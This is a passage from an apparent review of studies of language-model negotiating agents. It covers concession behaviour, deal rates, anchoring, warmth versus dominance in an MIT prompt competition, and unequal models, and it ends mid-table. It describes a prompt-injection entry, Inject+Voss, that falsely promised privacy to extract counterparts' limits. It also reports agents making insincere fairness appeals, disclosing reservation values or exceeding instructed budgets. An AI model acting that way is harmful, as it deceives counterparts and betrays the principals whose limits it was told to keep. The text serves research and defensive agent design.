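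RL2 kept its match rate above 90% as a carrier by conceding too much. Its shipper version earned significantly less than each of its eight rivals in two of the three markets. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced one negotiation in which RL2 opened at about 94% of the most it was allowed to pay, and the counterpart accepted at once. They blame its training, where the input describing its other negotiations never varied, so it couldn't learn to hold out when it had good alternatives. The rewards may also have contributed. On a scale where the best possible price earned one point, RL received zero for a failed negotiation, while RL2 lost half a point.

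No agent came first in every market and role. In the balanced market, ML2, RL, OPT2 and OPT were statistically tied as carriers, but as shippers ML2 came eighth and OPT2 seventh. When carriers were scarce, bargaining skill hardly affected what shippers earned, and none of the 36 comparisons between shippers showed a significant difference in profit.

In a smaller market, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues compared nine language models with R, OPT2 and ML2. Each model played 40 negotiations as a carrier and 40 as a shipper. Against OPT2 and ML2, the two strongest, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and better in none. They did better against R, with ten significant losses and four wins. Two of those wins came from models that seldom found a match, and so scored zero while R lost money.

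None of these models was a frontier system. They had 1 to 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and all had been released by January 2025. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran them on one workstation with a single fixed prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found a match only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding the 90-second limit on that machine, so its match rate doesn't measure how well it bargains. Llama 3.3, also with 70 billion parameters, earned the highest average profit of any shipper, $1,264 against $1,163 for R, though the difference wasn't significant. The comparison is good evidence that small language models with a plain prompt bargain worse than a well-designed formula, but weak evidence about the agents people can use now. Some developers have since used a fixed schedule to choose the price and a language model to write the message.

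## Laboratory tests: how language models concede

When a language model chooses the offers as well as the words, its concession policy comes from its training and a few lines of instructions. No formula defines this policy, so researchers have to observe it. They set both sides' reservation values, let the models bargain, and calculate how much each offer concedes. NegotiationArena, a test platform from 2024, did this with ultimatum games, trades and price negotiations. Later tests have compared language models with formulas, game theory and people.

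### What a high deal rate hides

The deal rate is a poor measure of a negotiator, though language models look best on it. An agent that always paid $99 for the bicycle would almost never lose a deal, but its principal would gain $1 each time.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark that shows how much one misses by looking only at deal rate. Thirteen models each bargained over a price 1,800 times, half the time as the buyer. The counterpart was always the same program, with a hidden reservation value, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A formula chose its offers, and a language model only put them into words. Every model faced the same series of counterparts, so the differences in the results come from the models.

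The table covers the negotiations in which a deal was possible. A failed negotiation counts as zero surplus.

| Agent | Deals closed | Average share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| Fixed formula | 99.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |

The fixed formula gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It closed as many deals as Doubao and slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, but won much less than either. In a version of the test with resale values and costs, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 scenarios and the best fixed formula earned $48,776, although the two walked away equally often.

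In the remaining third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides. Only one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, ever made a deal in those, and it did so 0.17% of the time. Most models therefore kept to the limit they had been given and lost money by settling too generously within it. (Stronger models have appeared since this test, so the ranking is out of date.)

The gap is wider when agents negotiate more than the price. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks. Claude reached a deal close to the Pareto frontier 21.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.5% of the time. Each reached a deal that was both efficient and reasonably balanced only about 8% of the time.

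### Slow deals and loss-making deals

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a game-theoretic ideal. A seller and a buyer negotiated the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. The seller could make each unit for $30 and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The parties took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by a factor both knew.

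The benchmark is a Bayesian equilibrium in which the seller learns about demand from the buyer's proposals. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Talks that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Surplus captured, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Surplus captured, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

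The alarming result in the last row depends on how heavily the researchers penalized delay. Some of the parties had a discount factor of 0.4, so a deal in the third round was worth only 16% as much to them as the same deal in the first. A purchasing department would not lose 84% of its gain because two programs exchanged a few more messages. Liang and Xu call the measure a stress test. For a firm whose agents finish within minutes, 95.4% is the more relevant figure.

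The stronger models seem to have used the extra rounds to search for a better contract. Each company's best model took 3.25 rounds on average and captured 98.9% of the surplus before delay costs, while the weakest models took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. Not all of the stronger models searched efficiently. Qwen3-Max was the slowest of the nine at 3.75 rounds, and delay reduced its share from 98.7% to 50.8%.

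The 98.9% also includes deals that the models had been instructed to refuse. The weakest group of models made contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 36.2%. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the best models.

Newer models may still have this problem. *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off than no deal, even though it knew its own value or cost. Liang and Xu recommend that software check the profit on each contract before an agent can accept it. For the bicycle, the software would only need to compare the price with $100.

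### More generous than people

High deal rates could come from skill at finding acceptable terms or from generosity. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of generosity by comparing 216 people with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a program written for the task.

Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as four green chips for three red ones, and the other two accepted or refused. The people kept what they gained in real money. The program was a Bayesian agent, which estimated the other players' values from what they had accepted and refused, then proposed the swap with the highest expected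 profit.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People mostly proposed to exchange equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. A fair number of the models' proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, but they achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gain, depending on the number of colours.

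Total gain is a bad measure of generosity, because whatever one player gives away, another receives. A group of three pushovers can score as well as a group of three hard bargainers. Qian and colleagues also never put different kinds of players in the same group, so their experiment doesn't show how much a person or a Bayesian agent would have taken from GPT-4o. They suspect it would be a lot, possibly because of training on cooperative conversations. Both language models date from 2024, and far stronger ones have appeared since.

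Newer evidence from a different setting suggests the same thing. The review *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes supply-chain experiments in which language models behaved much like people but were more likely to reach a deal.

Part of this readiness to agree comes from the instructions. In a car-buying experiment in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), the prompt told both agents that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal above their reservation value was better than none. Developers who want to avoid lost deals could easily write the same instructions into a real product.

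Models don't always become more accommodating as the talks go on. *Who Should Know What?* tested copies of the same model against each other in negotiations limited to six messages. When the agents had full information, 17 of 30 negotiations reached a final offer, and in 13 of those 17 the agent asked for more than it had in its previous proposal. With only coarse information, 5 of 30 reached a final offer, and in 2 of those 5 the agent asked for more. Another negotiation, between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller, failed because the seller refused a final price that would have given it 3.6 and the buyer only 0.6. The samples are small, and the information also affected which talks lasted until the final offer, but these results are still a reason not to assume that every current model gives in near a deadline.

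### The first number

Cosentino and colleagues had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the model, the delivery date and the warranty. Each agent's preferences were random, so one seller might care mostly about price and another about the delivery date. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and a second set of experiments used DeepSeek-R1. (Both are open models from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.)

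In 123 deals for a sedan, the first price mentioned strongly predicted the final price, but how much the buyer or seller cared about price predicted very little. The opening figure therefore probably didn't just reflect the agent's preferences. If sellers who cared most about price had simply opened higher and held out, their preferences would have predicted the final price too.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested anchoring in GPT and Gemini models by having the seller start at $550 or $520, or letting the buyer name the first price. The average price was lowest when the buyer went first. Some buyers then weakened their own anchor by following an offer with a lower one. A human seller would probably take that as bad faith, and it leaves a counterpart unsure whether any offer still stands.

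Going first isn't always an advantage. In the supply-contract experiment, buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did. Those models knew the formulas for both sides' profits, which gave them a better basis for reasoning than the first offer. This suggests that a buyer's agent can easily protect itself by working out its fair point and writing it down before it reads the seller's opening price.

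A number in the prompt may also act as an anchor. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied the sale of a house for which the buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000. The study used records of people negotiating the same sale and ran 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini). Each model bargained with a copy of itself.

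To describe the shape of the concessions, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer(*x*) = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn, *d* is the middle of the curve, *b* is half the total distance the negotiator moves, *a* sets how quickly the negotiator moves and *c* sets when. The curve is S-shaped, so it can describe someone who holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. The time-based schedules that Faratin and colleagues used can only speed up or slow down.

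People roughly followed this pattern. They made their concessions in a short burst, their curves centred within $500 of $230,000, and they usually settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits. The models' buyer curves centred on $225,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at that price, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

The best price a buyer could get was $225,000, the lowest the seller could accept. Shah and colleagues describe the buyers' fixation on that price as a failure to see how much room they had, but it was the seller agents that failed, by giving away the entire $10,000 surplus. Several of them had disclosed their reservation value early on, against their instructions.

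The buyers may not have arrived at $225,000 by reasoning either. The prompts that Shah and colleagues published for a later part of the study give the buyer that amount as a "target price." If the main experiment used similar wording, the buyers were repeating a number from their instructions.

Their measure of rigidity also needs care, because it leaves out *b*, the size of the concessions. It is 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns, and it is close to 1 when a negotiator makes all its concessions in one short burst. People scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign of over-compliance. But this buyer seems hardly to have moved from $225,000, which suggests that it wasn't compliant.

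### Knowing what the other side wants

A good negotiator who learns that the buyer badly wants the bicycle lock will charge for it. To test whether language models do this, Cosentino and colleagues gave one or both agents a ranked list of what the other side cared about. They ran 100 negotiations for each condition. A score of 0 means a deal is no better than walking away, and a score of 1 means it is the agent's ideal deal.

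| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and did not appear to help the seller. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its margin of error, while the seller's loss of 0.044 could be chance. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

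In their written reasoning, the sellers correctly identified the buyer's priorities from the list. They moved their offers toward those priorities but didn't ask for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead.

This problem persisted even though the informed agents' prompts told them never to give such things away for nothing. In a second experiment, both agents had to write down what they would concede and what they would demand before making each offer. Their individual offers looked more sensible, but the deals were no more efficient. Among informed Qwen agents, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

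Models can make better use of definite facts about a counterpart than of probabilities. In TERMS-Bench, telling Claude Opus 4.7 the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance closed the whole gap between its results and those of a near-optimal program. Giving it the correct probabilities for each type of counterpart closed only 1% of the gap. A known limit is easy to act on, since the agent can offer slightly more than the seller's minimum and wait. A real agent will usually have probabilities instead, and it will have to estimate them itself. In this test, the leading models' estimates of their counterparts got no better over ten rounds and sometimes got worse.

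Zhang and colleagues found that models did worse against counterparts whose messages reflected their stance. All 13 models won less of the surplus, by 1 to 6 percentage points, than they did against otherwise identical counterparts whose messages revealed little. The researchers think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them brittle. The gap was smaller when the models bargained over real products with known price histories.

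A developer could hide the counterpart's messages from the part of the agent that sets the price. That would remove the penalty, but it would also prevent the agent from adjusting its price when a seller makes a good argument for $82.

### Bargaining power changes little

Someone who can wait, or has another buyer, should get a better price. Shah and colleagues rewrote the house prompts to make one side strong or weak. For instance, a weak seller wanted to sell quickly in a recession, and a strong buyer had other houses to choose from. The table gives the typical price in thousands of dollars when the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby.

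| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get more than a weak one, and a weak buyer should pay more than a strong one. Only GPT-4.1-mini showed either pattern, and only for the buyer. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini didn't respond to these differences in strength, while o4-mini got almost $9,000 more for the desperate seller than for the confident one.

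The two limits did not change between scenarios. If these reservation values already reflected each party's alternatives, the Nash solution was $230,000 throughout, and a negotiator could reasonably ignore the story. But no model settled at $230,000 in every scenario, as that reasoning would require.

The supply-contract experiment is a cleaner test because bargaining power came from the discount factors, and theory predicts their exact effect. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's benchmark share of the surplus was about 13%, but the models gave the buyer 40.2%. When the seller was the impatient one, the buyer's benchmark share was about 91%, but the models gave the buyer 70.9%. The buyer's share rose with its relative patience, as theory predicts, but only by about two-fifths of the predicted amount.

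It isn't clear whether an agent that splits the surplus roughly evenly, regardless of patience, is making a mistake. The split is consistent with the argument of the bicycle seller who has to move abroad on Friday, that being in a hurry is no reason to deserve less. But a principal who could have waited without much loss might object. The experiment can't distinguish a preference for equality from a failure to work out what patience is worth.

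The results also depended on which company made the model. When copies of the same model bargained, the buyer got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. In negotiations between the companies' best models, Gemini-3-Pro won 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. Much of a Qwen buyer's success against a Qwen seller therefore comes from the seller's weak bargaining rather than the buyer's skill.

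A stronger model from the same company did better in either role. GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini and kept about 65% of the surplus, whereas GPT-5-mini kept about 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. The stronger seller held out for almost half a round longer on average. (Stronger models than either have appeared since.)

These habits are consistent enough for a counterpart to learn. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five bargaining styles, such as opening firmly and holding, or opening firmly and then conceding. No model changed style when it faced a different kind of counterpart. The counterpart in TERMS-Bench followed a fixed formula and never learned from one negotiation to the next. The surplus figures therefore don't measure how exploitable the models are, and even the top-ranked model could lose badly to a seller who had studied it.

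### Few tests of honest disagreement

In most of these experiments, neither side has a fair point. Each agent has a limit and an instruction to do well, and the researchers score the surplus. Such a test can show that an agent gave up $12, but not whether the seller was sincere or pretending.

Even a benchmark that scores fairness may not help. *From Chats to Markets* expresses each party's gain as a share of the largest possible total, multiplies the two shares, and treats a deal as fair if the product is at least 0.20. In the bicycle sale, every price from about $57 to $83 would pass. The measure catches lopsided deals, but it accepts both $70 and $82, the two prices the parties are arguing about.

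The study that comes closest to testing conflicting norms is about hospital resources rather than prices. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents divide scarce resources, including three intensive-care beds and two ventilators, among eight patients. One agent received documents setting out an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the view that the worst-off should come first. The other received no such documents, or was instructed to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater medical need. After three rounds of debate, the first agent had moderated the second's bias without fully converting it. The final allocation sometimes met standards of fairness that neither agent would have met alone.

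This shows that an agent with a stated principle can influence an agent without one. It is weaker evidence about honest disagreement, because only one side had a principle and neither had anything to lose. The models tested, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, are also well behind current ones.

Another approach is to keep the demand the same and vary the reason for it. In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025), one agent proposed to split resources 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3, with or without a justification, and in a respectful or a dismissive tone. Both the justification and the tone significantly affected whether the other agent accepted, even when the split was identical. This was a small pilot study, but it applies directly to the seller who says that $82 is the going rate. The experiment compared giving a reason with giving none, so it can't show whether a true reason works better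 than an invented one.

An older study suggests that false claims can work very well. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people haggled with a chatbot that was selling a car. When buyers made up defects, the chatbot treated them as real and lowered its price below the limit it had been given. When one person falsely told it that it had made a mistake, it paid the buyer a large sum and kept the car. Such crude lies seem much less likely to work on current models, since the models in TERMS-Bench rarely broke their limits, though nobody in that test made up defects.

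The house sale provides some unintended evidence about the effect of market prices. When Shah and colleagues removed the description of the house and the recent sales nearby, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in all six of their scenarios. With that information, it settled between $230,000 and $233,800. The most similar of the nearby houses had sold for $233,600. The comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had removed only the sales, but it fits the idea that market prices influence a model's offers more than either side's bargaining power does.

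Language models can also appeal to fairness for strategic reasons. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare the agents' messages with their private reasoning, and it found cases in which an agent argued for fairness while reasoning only about its own profit. Google's models did this 9.3 percentage points more often as sellers than as buyers, while Qwen models did it 8.7 points more often as buyers. Self-interested reasoning doesn't prove that an appeal is insincere, since a seller can want more money and also believe that it is due. But a buyer's agent can't assume that a language model's appeals to fairness are sincere.

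How models react to slightly unfair offers also matters, because most honest disagreements are small. In *Outraged AI* (2025), players could pay to punish someone for an unequal division. People punished more as the division became more unequal, but the models, which included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, punished a 16:14 split almost as readily as a 20:10 one. An agent with this habit would treat a seller who wanted $72 much like one who wanted $80. Yudkowsky's acceptance rule, by contrast, refuses $72 only about 6% of the time. However, punishing differs from refusing an offer, and a model that is strict in one game may be lenient in another.

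When models do share a norm, it is often an equal split. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied pairs of agents that had to divide resources between projects with different needs. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a resource, and almost half of those rounds had a poor outcome for the pair. Unequal requests can turn out badly too, so the figure doesn't prove that equal requests were to blame. The study attributes the poor outcomes to agents choosing an equal division instead of asking each other what they needed. In the bicycle sale, that would mean agreeing on $70 without anyone mentioning the lock.

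Honest disagreement would be easy to test directly. Researchers could tell one agent that an equal split is fair and the other that the going rate is fair, then replace some of the second group with agents told to pretend they hold that view. They could measure how often each concession policy loses a deal with a sincere counterpart and how much it concedes to a pretender. Repeating the test after the pretenders had seen the results would show whether the policy had led them to ask for more.

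## Competitions and simulated markets: tactics, manipulation and unequal models

The laboratory tests mostly gave every agent the same instructions. In a real market, one principal may tell an agent to be ruthless while another tells it to make friends, and some principals will have better models than others. Two 2025 studies explored these differences. In one, people wrote competing instructions for a single model. In the other, nine models bargained under the same instructions.

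### One model, 197 sets of instructions

In February 2025, a team based at MIT ran an online competition in which anyone could enter a prompt for a negotiating agent. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in June 2026. The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries, and about 31% had considerable or extensive negotiating experience. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, competed over a used table, and then revised their prompts for a final round of 197 agents.

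One of the final negotiations was over the price of a used chair, and was much like the bicycle sale. The seller could return the chair to a shop for $40 and the buyer could buy a similar one for $120, so they had $80 to divide. The other two were over an employment contract and a rental contract. Each covered several terms that mattered more to one side than to the other, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. Agents that failed to agree got nothing for the chair and 500 out of a possible 3,500 points for a contract.

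Each agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles. Including the earlier round over the table, there were 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers told it to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice.

The overall ranking depended on how much an agent won for itself, how much the two sides won together, how few messages it needed, and how satisfied its counterpart was. The counterpart, also an AI, rated its satisfaction on a standard questionnaire. In a separate check, the researchers had an AI answer the questionnaire from a human negotiator's side, and its ratings correlated with the human's own at 0.58.

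Vaccaro and colleagues measured style by having another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised warmth and dominance. They defined warmth as friendliness, empathy and a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side, and dominance as being assertive and pressing one's own interests. One of the researchers independently scored a fifth of the prompts and largely agreed with the model's scores. "Mr. Nice Guy" got 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, while "The Art of the Deal" got 0 and 100. A prompt could score high on both, as "Therapist 2.0" did with 95 and 85.

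The table gives the difference in an agent's own result that went with a score 50 points higher on either scale.

| | Chair | Employment contract | Rental contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | $27.64 | 1,634 points | 1,900 points |
| Warmer by 50, all talks | +$3.00 | +112 | +226 |
| Warmer by 50, completed deals only | −$1.00* | −33 | −90 |
| More dominant by 50, all talks | +$3.00 | +26* | −17* |
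| More dominant by 50, completed deals only | +$4.00 | +28 | +10* |

(An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

Warm agents got slightly worse terms but made more deals. In the chair sale, 50 extra points of warmth went with a rise in the deal rate from about 68% to about 78%. The two sides' combined score also rose, by 338 points for the employment contract and 522 for the rental. Among completed deals, though, warmth made no significant difference to the combined score, so the gain came from reaching agreement more often rather than from finding better trades.

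The counterpart's satisfaction also depended on whether there was a deal, and hardly at all on how pleasant the agent had been. It averaged between 4.4 and 5.0. The extra warmth went with a rise of about a quarter of a point for the chair and half a point for the contracts, but among completed deals the rise was at most 0.02.

Warmth and dominance had modest effects, together explaining no more than 1% of the variation in what agents won from one negotiation to the next. MIT Sloan's press release, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), says warm agents "consistently outperformed" cold ones, which is right about the direction of the effect but overstates its size.

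### Being pleasant about a firm price

An agent's average gain is its chance of a deal multiplied by its gain per deal. In the competition, warmth was mostly associated with a higher chance of a deal and dominance with a larger gain per deal, so both can raise the average. Dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the negotiations, which suggests that counterparts tolerate firmness better than rudeness.

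Two of the published transcripts show the difference firmness makes. Mr. Nice Guy, selling the chair, opened at $100, thanked the buyer in every message and accepted $80 as a gesture of goodwill. Therapist 2.0 was just as friendly, but its author had also told it to open with an extreme price and never reveal its limit. It started at $150 and came down to $135, $130, $128 and then $126, with a small cushion thrown in. The buyer paid $126 even though it could have got a similar chair for $120.

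The Art of the Deal had instructions to deceive, threaten and always claim victory. In its transcript, it called the buyer's $120 offer laughable and demanded $140. The buyer left, so the agent gave up an $80 gain. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, so it did poorly even on the share of value it claimed for itself.

In the bicycle sale, this suggests that the buyer's agent should keep its price separate from its manner. It can agree that similar bicycles sell for $82, say that it understands why the seller thinks that fair, and still offer $70. It shouldn't offset a firm price with concessions, or a generous one with rudeness. But nobody gave the agents in the competition a sincere belief in a different fair price, as this seller has, so it is a guess that a friendly refusal would keep the seller talking.

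In the first round, warmth was associated with higher gains, and dominance made no significant difference to them. Entrants seem to have drawn a different lesson. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, the average prompt became less warm and more dominant after they saw the first round's results. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best.

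The advantage of warmth depends on how many deals would otherwise fail. An agent that raises its deal rate from 68% to 78% can give up about 13% of its gain on each deal and still break even. The best models in TERMS-Bench already closed over 99% of the possible deals, so warmth could add almost none, whereas the competition's GPT-4o-mini closed only 52%. A warm agent built on a current model might therefore get its principal slightly worse terms and few extra deals.

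How well warmth and firmness work also depends on each side's alternatives. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will stay however badly the other behaves. Warmth is also worth less to someone with a good alternative, who loses little if the deal fails. In the freight market, the carrier's agent that held out for the best prices lost most of its jobs once shippers could easily hire somebody else. But in the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues ran, a refused proposal only used up a turn, and the program that made demanding proposals did best.

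A counterpart gains more from an agent's warmth than the agent does. In the rental negotiations, 50 extra points of warmth were associated with 228 more points for the warm agent and 325 more for its counterpart. This is not a reason to avoid warmth if the agent would otherwise have lost the deal, but a principal might reasonably want to know about it.

### Does warmth cause the better results?

The competition can't settle this, because the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. Therapist 2.0's prompt, for example, also contained sound advice about opening offers and secrecy. NegoMate, the overall winner, worked through its goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining. It came first in contract points and second in counterpart satisfaction, and its careful preparation could explain both results.

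The scoring also affected how valuable warmth looked. The satisfaction rating counted toward the overall ranking, so an agent that pleased its counterparts could beat one that got more money. The organisers also chose to award 500 points for failing to agree on a contract. If they had chosen 1,500, agents would have lost less by failing to agree, and warmth would have looked less valuable.

Experiments that assign the agent a personality are better evidence of cause, and their results are less encouraging. In simulated low-stakes negotiations, *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that making an agent more agreeable moderately lowered the points it won and did not increase the number of deals. Agreeableness isn't quite the same as warmth, since an agreeable agent may also be more willing to give in, but the result fits the competition's finding that warm agents got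 worse terms.

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) tested the other extreme, agents with a disagreeable personality. These GPT-4o agents still moved off their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% for ordinary agents, but accepted an offer in only 1%. The personality barely affected their willingness to make new offers but seems to have changed their acceptance condition. A developer who adjusts an agent's tone could therefore unintentionally change when it accepts, which is a reason to leave acceptance to a separate rule.

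Studies of people also conflict. *Personality engineering with AI agents*, by Vaccaro and Curhan, describes one in which communicating warmly when only the price was at stake led to worse economic results, and another in which displays of positive emotion made a deal more likely. Both findings could be right, since the same combination appeared in the competition. Vaccaro and Curhan propose experiments that set warmth and dominance independently and also vary the counterpart. They warn that the results may differ between underlying models.

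### Getting an agent to reveal its limit

Inject+Voss, one of the most successful entries at claiming value, used prompt injection. It asked counterparts for their fallback offers and falsely assured them that the answer would stay private. In the published example, a buyer's agent replied that it would go up to $120, and Inject+Voss sold it the chair at that price, taking the whole $80 of surplus.

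Inject+Voss came second in value claimed but finished in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which badly hurt its overall ranking. That would matter little to a user who only wanted money from a single sale. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't systematically measure how often such attacks work, and the competition can't show whether current models would be fooled by the same request.

Agents also revealed their limits when nobody had attacked them. Vaccaro and colleagues print six chair negotiations, and in all six the buyer mentions the $120 shop price in its first message. The buyers seem to have meant this as an argument for a lower price, but mentioning it revealed the most they had any reason to pay. Two of the sellers also mentioned the $40 they could get from the shop. Six selected examples can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that telling an agent to bargain well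 isn't enough to keep its limit secret.

A clock-based concession schedule that ends at the buyer's limit fails completely once the seller knows that limit. Yudkowsky's acceptance rule holds up better. If the seller's limit is $40 and the seller knows the buyer's is $100, demanding $100 still earns the seller no more than asking for $70.

Knowing that the buyer's limit is $100 helps a seller who lies about their own limit. A seller who doesn't know it risks ending the talks by claiming to need $105, while one who does can claim to need $98 and be offered $99. The rule then protects the buyer only if the agent asks for proof that the seller needs $98.

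The most reliable way to protect the user's limit is to withhold it from the language model that writes the messages, because the model can't be tricked into revealing a number it never received. Separate software could store the $100 limit and give the model only the next price to offer. The counterpart might still infer the limit from the sequence of offers, as it can with a clock-based schedule, so a policy that would work even if the counterpart knew the limit is safer still.

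### When one side has the better model

The story of the iPhone bought for $900 comes from Stanford HAI's account of a simulated consumer market, which Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products (vehicles, electronics and houses) and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. Nine models bargained over 50 of the products, each playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the cost and only the buyer knew the budget.

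Zhu and colleagues measured inequality by treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak, then comparing 39 cases in which every pairing made a deal.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
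| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

By overpaying 2%, two of the weak buyers lost about half the discount that a strong agent would have got. Weak sellers did much worse. Stanford HAI describes their loss as up to 14% of profit, but the percentages compare sale prices, so the loss of profit must have been greater. For example, a shop that buys something for $80 and normally sells it for $100 loses 70% of its profit if the price falls by 14%.

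The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's throughout. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the choice of buyer's model changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points, compared with 14.9 points for the choice of seller's model when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. One likely reason is that even a weak buying agent could see the retail price and rarely paid more, whereas a weak selling agent could be talked down a long way before it reached its cost.

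The dollar figures mostly reflect houses rather than phones, since the average payment in the 39 cases was around $1.4 million. GPT-3.5 was also already old in 2025, so the gap between it and DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence about the gap between two current products. But Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen models got better deals in both roles, across sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Better models on both sides wouldn't remove this kind of inequality, because it depends on the difference between them.

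Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI in June 2025 that he wouldn't trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase. He might answer differently now, since *PieArena: Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* describes newer agents that negotiate better than trained business students.

### Agents that exceed their budgets

Zhu and colleagues gave buyers five different budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. The instructions told the agent to reject any price above its budget. Most models broke this rule occasionally:

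| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
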